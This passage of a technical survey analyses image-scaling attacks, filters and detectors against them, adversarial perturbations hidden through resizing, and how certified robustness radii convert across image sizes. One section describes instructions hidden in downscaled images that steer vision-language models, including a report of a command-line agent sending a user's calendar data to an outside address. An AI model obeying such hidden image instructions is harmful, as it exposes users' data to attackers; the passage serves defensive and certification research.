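Quiring and colleagues also designed attacks for kernels that average many pixels, which the standard attack was not built for. Against Pillow, they let the attacker change two pixels per window freely and limited all other changes to 10 grey levels to keep the source recognisable. In 120 pairs at scale factors between 4 and 5, the attack never reached the target for the bilinear kernel. It did so once for bicubic, but the target was plainly visible in the full-size image. The attack failed because the two free pixels carry too little weight.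 For example, at s = 4, the two central pixels of Pillow's bilinear window carry 44% of the weight along an axis, so even the largest possible change to both, together with 10 levels everywhere else, moves the output by less than half of the full range.

The attacks on the box filter used two strategies. One spread the smallest possible change over each block, and the other changed as few pixels as possible, setting them to black or white until the block's mean reached the target value. Both reached the target every time, but parts of the target were visible in every modified image. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB for the first strategy and 6.7 dB for the second, which usually changed about half of the pixels. When the attacker could pick the source that most resembled the target after scaling, the 100 best pairs averaged 16 dB and 12 dB respectively, and the target was still visible.

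Quiring and colleagues present these attacks as a best effort, but the operator norm of the box filter implies that no attack could do much better. Since ‖R‖₂ = 1/s, moving the resized image by an ℓ2 distance D takes a raw change of at least s · D. The raw image has s² times as many values, so the change per raw value is at least as large as the difference per value between the target and the resized source. The PSNR of the attack image therefore cannot exceed the PSNR between those two small images, apart from the tolerance ε, no matter how large the raw image is. An average of 8.6 dB corresponds to a difference of about 0.37 per value, which is plausible for two unrelated photographs.

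PSNR does not fully capture what people see, but here it is consistent with human perception. From far enough away, a picture blurs into local averages, and the attacker has set those averages to match the target.

### Repairing the pixels and detecting the attack

Box filtering can blur details that a classifier needs, and it is slower than copying single pixels. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed repairing the raw image before an otherwise vulnerable resize. The defender knows the kernel and therefore which pixels it uses. The selective median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of a window of 2s × 2s raw pixels, leaving out all the pixels that the kernel uses. At s = 4, a nearest-neighbour window has 64 pixels, of which 4 are copied and 60 remain. The selective random filter uses a random pixel from the same window instead, which is faster because it does not sort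 the values.

Neither filter let any of the successful attacks through. The share of images for which VGG19 returned the correct label again was:

| Filter | Attack images | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| Selective median | 99.6% to 100% | 98.9% to 99.6% |
| Selective random | 88.1% to 97.7% | 89.1% to 98.0% |

The ranges cover seven combinations of library and kernel. The random filter's lower figures for unmodified images show that its losses come mostly from its own noise rather than the attack. Both filters ran almost ten times faster than VGG19.

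An attacker who knows about the median filter must also change the pixels in its windows. Moving a median to an arbitrary value requires changing up to about half of the window, and Quiring and colleagues prove that their strategy makes the fewest and smallest changes possible when windows do not overlap. In their experiments, the filter held until the attacker could change 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces. In a second user study, participants noticed the target in the vast majority of cases. In the rest, the image was often too distorted for them to name the classes in it. Quiring and colleagues note that they cannot give a general bound like those of certified defences, because the number of changes depends on the source and target.

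Repairing an image does not reveal that someone attacked it. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) detect attacks by looking for the regular spacing of the changed pixels. This spacing produces peaks in the raw image's frequency spectrum at multiples of the resized side length. For an image shrunk from 1120 to 224 pixels, the peaks lie at 224 and 448 cycles per image width. Knowing these positions helps distinguish attacked images from ordinary photographs, which can have peaks elsewhere.

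The paper's methods detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. Attacks that insert only a small mark, for example to plant a hidden trigger in training data, are harder to detect. The frequency methods found 90% of these, and methods that compare pixels directly found at least 75%. The frequency methods failed against attackers who knew about the detector, but the pixel methods kept working, so the paper recommends using both.

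### Instructions hidden from vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They can also follow instructions written inside an image, so an attacker can target them with a hidden image that contains an instruction instead of a wolf.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by a security company, describes hidden instructions of this kind reaching the models behind six deployed products, including Google's Gemini web interface and Google Assistant. In one demonstration, a command-line tool that was set to approve actions without asking sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. The report shows that the attack works on real products but gives no success rates. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of downscaling them, and showing users the image that the model receives.

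Zeeshan and Satti (*Chameleon*, 2025) repeatedly adjusted the hidden change based on the model's answers. They tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 images. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% and 91% for two search methods. They call the changes imperceptible but did not test this with human viewers. The average changes of 0.085 and 0.069 per value correspond to about 21 and 23 dB, below the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues treat as a strong match.

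The most detailed measurements come from Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 textured pictures containing hidden sentences and asked four commercial models to describe each one, first at 512 × 512 pixels and then after shrinking it. An attack counted as successful if the sentence was missing from the first description and present in the second. Averaged over the four models, the success rate depended strongly on the final size:

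| Size after shrinking | Scale factor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The test compares a model's answers at two image sizes, and the paper does not claim that people cannot see the sentences. Models acted on a sentence much less often than they recognised it. When the pictures appeared on web pages that two of the models were operating, those models took the kind of action the attacker wanted in 4.00% and 3.67% of cases, compared with baselines of 2.33% and 1.67%.

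Box averaging, which stops the classic attack from staying hidden, made almost no difference here. In a separate test with 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area resampling (box averaging). With a median filter, JPEG compression or blurring, the rate stayed between 67% and 69%. This is probably because the hidden sentence is drawn in broad light and dark areas covered by fine texture, not in isolated pixels. Averaging removes the texture and keeps the sentence. A detector that compares the full-size picture with nine shrunken versions, and rejects it if text appears only in the shrunken ones, worked better. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images and rejected none of 70 harmless ones. After the attackers adapted to the detector, it still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images.

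### The certificate is centred on the wrong image

Suppose a classifier resizes 896 × 896 colour images to 224 × 224 with nearest-neighbour sampling, so that s = 4, and certifies the result with randomized smoothing. An attacker hides a wolf in a photograph of a sheep. The wolf and the resized sheep have a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 per value. The attacker changes 50,176 of the 802,816 raw pixels, or one in sixteen, which gives the PSNR of 22.5 dB in the table above. Over the three colour channels, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √150,528 ≈ 116.

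The resized image is the wolf, pixel for pixel. The system certifies it and reports, say, "wolf" with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The certificate is correct, and because nearest-neighbour resizing leaves the radius unchanged, it also holds for the raw image the attacker submitted. But the certified ball is centred on the wolf, while a person looking at the raw image sees a sheep.

The certificate for the original sheep photograph also remains true. It covers raw changes δ with ‖Rδ‖₂ < r, and in this attack ‖Rδ‖₂ is 116. Few ImageNet images have a certified radius r as large as 3.

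Abstaining when the certified radius is small does not help, because the target is an ordinary photograph and has an ordinary radius. The attacker can also try several wolf images and hide the one with the largest certified radius. Quiring and colleagues point out that a scaling attack would still work against a network that resisted all small adversarial perturbations, because the network would receive a clear picture of the wrong class.

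Better certification cannot close the gap either. To cover the change, a certificate around the resized sheep would need a radius above 116. That ball would contain the resized wolf, so the classifier would have to label a clear picture of a wolf "sheep". More generally, if two images have different certified labels, their balls cannot overlap, so the two radii add up to at most the distance between the images. If the sheep and the wolf had equal radii, neither could exceed 58, even with a perfect classifier.

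The same argument applies to the ℓ∞ norm. If the root-mean-square difference is 0.3, at least one value must differ by 0.3 or more, which is 77 grey levels, while RobustBench allows 4.

Antialiasing does not bring the attack inside the certified radius. With a box filter at s = 4, a radius of 0.5 on the resized image becomes 2 on the raw image, and the smallest change that replaces the sheep grows from 116 to 466. Both increase by a factor of 4, so the attack still exceeds the radius by the same factor. However, the attacker now has to change every raw value, by 77 levels on average, which people can see.

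A box filter also does not fully undo an attack made for nearest-neighbour resizing. Each block still contains one altered pixel out of 16, so the resized image moves by 116/16 ≈ 7.3, well outside a certified radius of 1 around the sheep. Quiring and colleagues observed this effect with VGG19, which after robust scaling no longer returned the target's class but did not always return the source's class.

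The median filter removes such traces, but it changes how a certified radius converts from the resized image to the raw one. If no raw value changes by more than ε, no median changes by more than ε, so an ℓ∞ radius carries over unchanged. In ℓ2, the windows overlap and each unused raw pixel lies in four of them. If one pixel is the median of all four, changing it by 0.1 can change four output pixels by 0.1, which doubles the ℓ2 size of the change. With nearest-neighbour resizing after the filter, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees only 0.25 on the raw image, compared with 2 for the box filter at s = 4.

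## Adversarial perturbations hidden in the pixels that are read

A scaling attack writes a whole second picture into the raw pixels that the kernel copies, which moves the resized image by an ℓ2 distance of 100 or more. Gao and colleagues used the same pixels to hide adversarial perturbations, which are much fainter changes that make a network mislabel a picture it would otherwise label correctly. For example, the network still receives a picture of a sheep, but the perturbation makes it label the picture "wolf".

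This attack needs a network that is sensitive to small changes, unlike a scaling attack, which works on any network. A robustness certificate can therefore rule out this attack. The perturbations are also about as large as typical certified radii, so we can compare the measured distances with the conversion rule.

### Searching with labels alone

Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit images and see the label, but not the network's scores or internals. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this situation. It starts from a large perturbation that already changes the label and shrinks it while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump, a later version, repeats three steps:

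1. Move from the altered image back towards the original until the label is about to change back.
2. Add random noise to that point many times, query the label each time, and combine the noise vectors into an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the wrong label.
3. Take a step in that direction and start again.

Applying the second step directly to the raw image wastes most of its noise. At s = 3, the plain bilinear kernel copies one pixel in nine, so when noise is spread over all raw pixels, on average only a ninth of its squared size falls on pixels that reach the network. The rest makes the perturbation larger but cannot change the label.

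Gao and colleagues instead draw the noise u for the resized image and map it back to the raw image. Mapping it exactly would require solving a small scaling attack for every noise vector. According to *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022), the slides for their conference talk, that takes about 1,000 optimisation steps for each of about 1,000 vectors, each time the attack updates the image. They replaced the exact mapping with a single gradient computation, which for a linear resize gives a multiple of Rᵀu.

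For plain bilinear resizing at a whole-number scale factor s, this mapping has exactly the right direction, although the paper calls it imprecise. Resizing Rᵀu gives u when s is odd and u/4 when s is even, and the attack uses only the direction of the noise. On 50 test images, the median perturbation was 1.68 with the full optimisation and 1.72 with the gradient.

### Face photographs at three sizes

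The main experiments used OpenCV's bilinear resizing and two networks that take 224 × 224 images. One was a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs, and the other was a ResNet-34 that predicts whether the mouth is slightly open in CelebA's celebrity photographs. Gao and colleagues chose 1,000 images for each network and prepared them at 672 × 672 pixels, and also tried 1120 × 1120 for the faces. These sizes give s = 3 and s = 5, both odd, so the resize copies single pixels and its ℓ2 norm is 1.

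They report the ℓ2 size of each perturbation divided by s, which is proportional to its size per value. A reported size of 1 means 0.66 grey levels per value, whatever the raw image's dimensions. Multiplying by s recovers the total ℓ2 size. The table gives the medians for HopSkipJump on CelebA, with the totals in brackets:

| Queries | 224 × 224, attacked directly | 672 × 672 | 1120 × 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
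| 10,000 | 5.26 | 1.73 (5.19) | 1.03 (5.15) |
| 15,000 | 4.16 | 1.37 (4.11) | 0.82 (4.10) |
| 20,000 | 3.58 | 1.17 (3.51) | 0.70 (3.50) |

In each row, the three totals are within about 2% of one another, as expected for an operator norm of 1, even though the largest image has 25 times as many pixels as the smallest.

The limit used for the paper's success rates needs the same conversion. With 20,000 queries and a limit of 2.0 on the reported measure, the attack succeeded on 18.3% of the images at 224 × 224, 86.2% at 672 × 672 and 100% at 1120 × 1120. But that limit allows a total ℓ2 change of 2 at 224 × 224, 6 at 672 × 672 and 10 at 1120 × 1120.

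Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get even better results by choosing a larger scale factor, but the rule predicts an exception at 896 × 896. There, s is 4 and OpenCV's bilinear kernel averages four raw pixels, which doubles the total change the attacker needs. At 10,000 queries the reported median should therefore be about 2.6, worse for the attacker than the 1.73 at 672 × 672. Gao and colleagues did not test an even scale factor.

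### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues also ran Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the wrong label lies closest. The medians are:

| Attack | Queries | 224 × 224, attacked directly | 672 × 672, as reported | 672 × 672, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 10,000 | 1.78 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| HopSkipJump | 15,000 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
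| Sign-OPT | 10,000 | 1.79 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| Sign-OPT | 15,000 | 1.22 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Sign-OPT | 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Sign-OPT's totals are within 5% of the direct attack's. HopSkipJump's are 24% lower at 10,000 queries and 11% lower at 20,000. Both attacks use the same network and resize, so the difference must come from HopSkipJump's search.

At s = 3 the smallest perturbation that changes the label has exactly the same ℓ2 size on the raw and the resized image. The distances were still falling, so neither search had reached that minimum, and two unfinished searches can stop at different distances. The lower totals on the raw image also show that the direct attack had missed a smaller perturbation, because resizing a raw image altered by 1.35 gives a 224 × 224 image altered by at most 1.35, with the same wrong label.

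An attack that uses the network's gradients depends less on chance. Gao and colleagues show one image attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method, a standard gradient-based attack, on a network trained to resist perturbations. The reported size of the perturbation was 17.44 on the resized image and 5.84 on the raw image. The raw-image figure corresponds to a total of 17.52, only 0.5% more than the total on the resized image, though this is a single example.

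The rule also changes how one of the paper's comparisons should be interpreted. Gao and colleagues tried attacking the resized image first and then hiding the result in the raw image with an ordinary scaling attack. Their joint method did better with 5,000 queries than this two-stage attack did with 20,000. They explain that perturbations found by querying labels lie just past the boundary between two labels, so a slightly inaccurate hiding step can restore the original label. At s = 3, however, the hiding step can be exact, because writing the altered values directly onto the copied pixels reproduces the altered 224 × 224 image. Hiding the 20,000-query result this way would give a reported median of 0.94/3 ≈ 0.31, close to the joint attack's 0.28.

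### An attack distance is an upper limit on a certificate

Every successful attack produces a raw image with a different label, and that image's distance from the original is an upper limit on the true raw radius. A sound certificate for the same system cannot exceed this limit. The median total ℓ2 distance is 0.84, so at least half of the attacked ImageNet images have a true raw radius no larger than that, and no sound method could certify more than half of them beyond it.

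Attacks can therefore catch a wrong conversion. Suppose someone certifies a 224 × 224 image to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, assumes the system downscales with a box filter, and claims a radius of 1.5 on the 672 × 672 original. If the system uses plain bilinear, an attack that finds an adversarial perturbation of norm 0.84 disproves the claim. The attack is consistent with the correct certified radius of 0.5 on the original, so the true radius lies between 0.5 and 0.84.

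An attack distance is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. HopSkipJump's median distance on the resized ImageNet images fell from 1.78 to 0.94 when the query budget doubled, and more queries would probably have lowered it again. *Decision-Based Black-Box Attack Specific to Large-Size Images* (Wang and Wang, 2022) reports that on large images most decision-based attacks need many queries or end with relatively large perturbations. The limit can therefore be especially loose for a raw image of several megapixels.

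A poorly chosen attack can make a system look robust. When Gao and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on the raw images without their noise sampling, the median perturbation at 20,000 queries was 0.82 in the reported measure, or 2.46 in total. Relying on that figure would overestimate the distance to the nearest wrong label by a factor of almost three, because most of the perturbation was in pixels that the resize does not use.

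The limit also applies only to the system that was attacked. Randomized smoothing turns a network into a different classifier, which may have a larger radius than the network alone.

### Which defences held

Gao and colleagues tested five defences against scaling attacks, and their attack bypassed four. They judged this by whether attacking the raw image gave a smaller reported perturbation than attacking the resized image directly.

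The median filter failed this test. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached a median perturbation of 0.68 behind the filter, compared with 0.94 for the direct attack. The filter makes large changes to its output harder, but a small change can take no more perturbation than it would with plain copying. Take a window with the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60. An attacker can raise the median from 0.50 to 0.51 by changing one pixel by 0.01. Raising it to 0.9, as hiding a different picture might require, means changing four pixels, with a total ℓ2 size of 0.72.

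The median filter initially hinders the search. If three pixels have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the attacker keeps raising the middle one, the median stops at 3 while the perturbation keeps growing. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated the attack direction as if the filter computed a weighted average of the values between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which spreads the change over several pixels. Without this adjustment, the median perturbation after 20,000 queries was 2.31.

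The median filter still increased the total ℓ2 perturbation needed. The reported 0.68 corresponds to a total of 2.04, more than twice the 0.94 needed on the resized image. A box filter would have tripled the 0.94. The median filter's gain is not guaranteed, because in the worst case for a median filter in front of a copying kernel, the original image's radius is only half the resized radius.

The three detectors, proposed by another team, look for traces of a hidden picture. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and measures the difference from the original. The second applies a minimum filter, and the third counts peaks in the frequency spectrum. The adversarial images were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in the first test, gave similar results in the second and showed no such peaks in the third. This is because the adversarial changes are much smaller than those that hide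 a picture. Hiding a wolf changes the copied values by about 77 grey levels, while a total of 0.84 spread over the same values changes each by about half a level.

Gao and colleagues show that a random filter, which replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour before the resize, makes the resize behave like a box filter on average. With a 3 × 3 window, a given raw pixel lands in each of nine positions with probability 1/9. The kernel weights of those positions add up to 1, so the pixel's expected weight is 1/9, the same as every other pixel's. The attacker does not know which pixels the system will copy and has to change them all. The filter held up in their tests, where even with access to the network's gradients they could not improve on the attack against the resized image.

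This protection holds only on average, and the conversion rule does not count it, because any single draw still copies one raw pixel per output and so has an ℓ2 norm of at least 1. A box filter provides the factor of s on every run. When Gao and colleagues used gradients to attack box resizing and Pillow's bilinear resizing, attacking the raw image again gave no advantage in the reported measure, as expected from norms of about 1/s.

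### Why the ℓ∞ norm shows no gain

Gao and colleagues measured only ℓ2 distances. They argue that the weakness of resizing mainly makes perturbations less visible, so it does not help an attacker limited by ℓ∞ distance. Such an attacker would need a step that discards information about the magnitude of pixel values.

The rule agrees with the paper's results for plain bilinear, the kernel the paper tested. Its ‖R‖∞ is 1, so leaving the unused raw pixels alone does not reduce the largest change. At odd scale factors, it does not reduce the total ℓ2 size either. The gain in the paper's results appears only after division by s.

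The argument fails for kernels with negative weights. With OpenCV's bicubic kernel at s = 4, for example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε on the original image can change a downscaled pixel by up to 1.89ε.

### Attacks on commercial systems

Gao and colleagues also attacked an image analysis service from Tencent, which uses OpenCV's bilinear resizing. They tested 100 ImageNet images with 3,000 queries each, which cost $1.18 per image. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the score of the original label from above 50% to below 10%. Within a reported perturbation of 2.0, attacks on the raw image succeeded for 51.7% of the images, compared with 21.8% for attacks on the resized image.

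The medians at 3,000 queries were 1.92 and 7.42. If the raw images again had s = 3, the first corresponds to a total of 5.76, noticeably below the second. This is only a rough test of the rule, because the search was still at a very early stage. The median for the direct attack rose from 6.64 to 7.42 between 2,000 and 3,000 queries.

*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vision-language models whose preprocessing is secret. It recovers the settings of several models by asking them to count the squares in a coloured grid. These models cut an image into small patches before processing it, and they miscount when the edges between squares fall on the boundaries between patches. The square sizes at which this happens reveal the patch size.

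GPT-4o's errors showed no regular spacing at first, which suggested that it resizes every image to one fixed size. Hu and colleagues then placed the grids on a larger black canvas, and errors appeared at regular intervals. On a 448-pixel canvas the interval was 14 pixels, so the resized image had to be 448/14 = 32 patches wide. To find its width in pixels, they resized images to several candidate sizes before submitting them. The answers stayed the same most often at 512 pixels, which gives patches of 16 pixels. The full procedure took about 48,000 queries, and they estimate that a smaller version costs $10 to $50.

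They then built perturbations on open models, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, while simulating GPT-4o's resizing. GPT-4o named the attacker's chosen class for 86.5% of 1,000 images, up from 78.5%. The optimisation also penalised perturbations that worked after Claude 3.7's preprocessing, and the success rate on that model fell from 13.5% to 4.5%.

This gain is consistent with the ℓ∞ analysis. Knowing the resize helps the attacker avoid a perturbation that the resize would blur or distort, but it does not reduce the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools a network. The experiment also shows that the same raw image can be harmful to one system and nearly harmless to another.

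Cakiroglu and colleagues did the opposite and visibly changed an image without changing what the model receives. They built pairs of images that become identical after resizing, even though the same question has opposite correct answers for the two originals. The models' outputs did not differ on any of the 18 pairs tested. The construction worked for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined. It also worked with box filtering at every whole-number scale factor for which they reproduced the resize exactly.

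## A certificate carried through resizing: the REaaS experiment

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the raw radius, and a certificate gives a lower one. Qu and colleagues computed lower limits for the same photographs at three sizes, using a network that accepts only one of those sizes.

A cloud service provider trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and lets clients query it. A client sends its labelled images, receives their feature vectors and trains a small classifier on those vectors. The encoder accepts only one input size, but clients have images of many sizes. Each client wants a certified ℓ2 radius on its own images.

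Certification is difficult with an ordinary service of this kind. Bound propagation needs the weights of every layer, which the provider keeps private. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, but the client has to send 100,000 queries per test image, one for each noisy copy. Qu and colleagues' design, Robust Encoder as a Service (REaaS), adds a second type of query. The client sends an image with a certified radius on its feature vector, and the server returns a radius on the image. Each test image then takes two queries, and the server's running time for a CIFAR-10 image fell from about 74 seconds to about 1 second.

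### From a radius on features to a radius on pixels

The client first certifies its own classifier, treating the feature vector as the input. This gives a radius r_F such that the label stays the same if the feature vector moves by less than r_F in ℓ2. The client can use bound propagation or smoothing. If it uses smoothing, it adds noise to the feature vector, not the image, on its own machine.

The server then looks for a large ρ such that no change to the image smaller than ρ can move the feature vector by r_F or more. It proceeds by binary search:

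1. Choose ρ halfway between the largest value that has passed so far and the smallest that has failed. The search starts with 0 and 10, so the first trial is 5.
2. For each of the encoder's 256 features, compute a limit on how far it can rise or fall when the image changes by at most ρ.
3. Square the larger of the two movements for each feature, add up the squares and take the square root. This limits the movement of the whole feature vector.
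4. If the result is below r_F, ρ passes. Otherwise it fails.

After 14 rounds the gap is below 0.001, and the server returns the largest ρ that passed. For example, if there were only two features and they could move by at most 0.3 and 0.4, the feature vector could move by at most 0.5, so ρ would pass for r_F = 0.6.

The second step uses CROWN, a form of bound propagation that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. For example, the common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input y lies between −1 and 3, its output never exceeds 0.75y + 0.75. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from a feature back to the image, gives one weighted sum of pixel values that the feature cannot exceed and another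 that it cannot fall below. Each weighted sum can change by at most ρ times the ℓ2 length of its list of weights. The feature can therefore move by at most this amount plus the gap between the weighted sum and the feature at the unchanged image.

The third step can greatly overestimate how far the feature vector moves, because it assumes that one perturbation can move all 256 features to their limits at once. If an encoder copied 256 pixels, an image change of size ρ could move the feature vector by at most ρ, but the calculation would allow √256 × ρ = 16ρ. Qu and colleagues prove that their limit on each feature is exact for an encoder with one linear layer, but the proof does not extend to the limit on all the features combined.

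Passing a single number from the client to the server also reduces the certified radius, since r_F does not contain information about which features the classifier depends on. Qu and colleagues measured this loss by applying bound propagation to the encoder and the classifier together, which requires access to both. This gave an average certified radius of 0.157 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.138 for REaaS. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it gave 0.286, compared with 0.258.

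### Resizing as the first layer

If the client's image is not 32 × 32, the server resizes it with bilinear interpolation. Because resizing multiplies the image by a matrix R, Qu and colleagues place R in front of the encoder as one more linear layer and treat the two together as a new encoder. The search does not change. If CROWN's formula for a feature has a row of weights λ over the resized pixels, the weights over the raw pixels are λR, and CROWN computes the length of λR instead of λ. The server therefore returns a raw radius, and the calculation never uses the operator norm of R.

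The conversion rule offers a shorter route, which is to run the search on the encoder alone and divide the result by ‖R‖₂.

### Radii at three image sizes

The encoder in the experiment has five layers with weights. Qu and colleagues trained it on Tiny-ImageNet without labels and added a penalty on the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average radius computed by bound propagation from 0.012 to 0.138. The client's classifier has two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

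REaaS tests resizing on 16 × 16 and 64 × 64 versions of CIFAR-10, whose original images are 32 × 32. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius on the images before the server resizes them. The ratios and the radii per value, in grey levels, are calculated from these averages.

| Image side | Bound propagation | Ratio to 32 | Per value | Smoothing of features | Ratio to 32 | Per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
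| 16 | 0.082 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.068 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.153 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.303 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 1.99 | 0.70 |

Qu and colleagues explain that a perturbation shrinks or grows with the image. The conversion rule gives how much the perturbation changes. For plain bilinear resizing from 64 to 32 with half-pixel centres, ‖R‖₂ is 1/2, so the raw radius is twice the radius on the resized image. Both measured ratios are close to 2.

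When the server enlarges an image from 16 to 32 pixels per side, each raw pixel contributes to up to four output pixels along an axis. In the one-axis matrix, the weights in each column add up to 2 and those in each row add up to 1, so the matrix's ℓ2 norm is at most √2. For both axes together, ‖R‖₂ is therefore at most 2. Brightening every pixel by the same amount reaches this limit, because the enlarged image has four times as many values, all changed by that amount. The raw radius is therefore at least half the radius on the enlarged image.

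The smoothing ratio of 0.44 is below one half, but this does not contradict the rule, which compares a raw image with its own enlarged version. Enlarging a 16 × 16 copy gives a blurred picture rather than the original 32 × 32 photograph, and the encoder may extract less reliable features from it. The averages also depend on accuracy. Qu and colleagues describe them as averages over correctly classified images, but an appendix equates them with the area under the certified accuracy curve, which assigns misclassified images a radius of zero.

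The ratio of 2.20 for bound propagation is harder to explain. For plain bilinear halving, RRᵀ = I/4, so λR is exactly half as long as λ. The same holds for the limits on the hidden neurons. CROWN therefore computes the same bounds for ρ on the resized image as for 2ρ on the raw image, and the radius of any given picture exactly doubles. The remaining 10% may come from the pictures themselves. If both resizes use plain bilinear weights, enlarging a photograph to 64 and shrinking it back replaces each pixel, along each axis, with 3/4 of itself plus 1/8 of each neighbour, so the encoder receives a slightly blurred photograph.

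The server may also have used an antialiased kernel, for which the radius can more than double. The paper mentions only "standard bilinear interpolation", which could mean a kernel with or without antialiasing. The sampling grid probably didn't just copy one input pixel to each output pixel, because the radius would then have stayed about the same.

Per value, the three sizes are almost equally robust, at 0.63 to 0.75 grey levels. The larger images have a larger total radius mainly because they have more values to spread a perturbation over.

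### When the extra layer beats dividing by the norm

Dividing by ‖R‖₂ makes the certified radius smaller than it needs to be whenever the changes R stretches most are not the ones the network is most sensitive to. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers overestimates its sensitivity for the same reason, and *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates how large that error can be. In an idealised network with five linear layers joined by activation functions, where each layer has one dominant direction unrelated to the next layer's, the product of the norms is about 100 times too large.

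There is no activation function between the resize and the encoder's first layer, so the effect can be worked out by hand. Take a row of two grey pixels, enlarged to four with bilinear weights:

```
R  =  [ 1     0   ]
      [ 3/4   1/4 ]
      [ 1/4   3/4 ]
      [ 0     1   ]
```

The ℓ2 norm of R is √2, and a change that brightens both pixels equally grows by this factor. Suppose the network has one feature, z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄, where z₁ to z₄ are the enlarged pixels, and the label stays the same as long as the feature changes by less than 0.2. This feature responds to fine alternating patterns. Its weights (1, −1, 1, −1) have ℓ2 norm 2, so the certified radius on the enlarged row is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

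- Dividing by the norm gives a raw radius of 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07.
- Multiplying the weights by R first gives (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71. The raw radius is 0.2/0.71 ≈ 0.28.

The second radius is exact and four times as large. Bilinear enlargement produces smooth transitions, so an attacker who controls only the two raw pixels can hardly create the alternating pattern that the feature responds to. If the feature were the sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄, the weights on the raw pixels would be (2, 2), and both methods would give 0.07.

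For a single linear feature λ, propagating the bound through R never gives a smaller radius than dividing the downscaled image's radius by ‖R‖₂, because ‖λR‖₂ ≤ ‖λ‖₂‖R‖₂. In a deep network it can, because CROWN may choose different linear bounds for the activations when R is included. Both radii are sound, so a system can compute both and report the larger.

How much there is to gain depends on the kernel. The following table applies to one linear feature with radius r on the resized image, and assumes half-pixel centres:

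| Resize | Raw radius from the norm | Raw radius through R |
|---|---|---|
| Box, whole-number s | s·r | s·r |
| Plain bilinear, odd s | r | r |
| Plain bilinear, even s | 2r | 2r |
| Plain bilinear, 449 to 224 | 1.0r | 1.0r to 2.0r |
| Triangle filter, s = 2 | about 2r | about 2r to 8r |
| Bilinear doubling | 0.5r | 0.5r or more, without limit |

In the first three rows, R shrinks every pattern on the resized image by the same factor, and the extra layer gives no improvement. These rows cover the whole-number scale factors at which plain bilinear resizing is easiest to analyse. Doubling has no upper limit because some patterns can never appear in an enlarged image, and no change to the raw image can affect a feature that responds only to those patterns.

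The 449-pixel image is the most useful case in practice because only a few outputs at its centre bring the norm close to 1. If a feature's weights are the same size everywhere in the resized image, going through R gives 1.5r.

### What the three sizes leave untested

The 64 × 64 images contain no detail that the 32 × 32 originals lacked. This does not affect the conversion, since R depends only on the image sizes and the kernel, but real 64 × 64 photographs could have a different average radius. Qu and colleagues resized every dataset to 32 × 32 before their main experiments, including STL-10, whose images are 96 × 96. The average radius of 0.090 that they report for STL-10 by bound propagation therefore applies to the 32 × 32 copies.

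Treating that resize as a layer would have tested a scale factor of 3. With plain bilinear interpolation and half-pixel centres, the raw radius would stay at 0.090, even though the raw image has nine times as many pixels. A box filter would raise it to 0.27. The experiment's pattern of larger radii for larger images may therefore not continue beyond 64 pixels.

Plain bilinear downscaling by a factor of 2 also leaves no unused pixels where an attacker could keep a decoy picture. Qu and colleagues did not test a scaling attack, and adding R to the encoder would not detect one.

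The encoder is also tiny by current standards. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it challenging to relate an ℓ2 limit on the input directly to a limit on a deep encoder's features, and one of its extensions smooths the encoder with Gaussian noise instead. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies the features of much larger encoders, including CLIP's ViT-L/14, and estimates its guarantees from 10,000 noise samples per image.

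## Randomized smoothing before or after resizing

Qu and colleagues derived a certificate for the raw image by analysing the resize and the encoder together. Randomized smoothing does not require that analysis, because its guarantee holds for any processing that turns the noisy image into a label.

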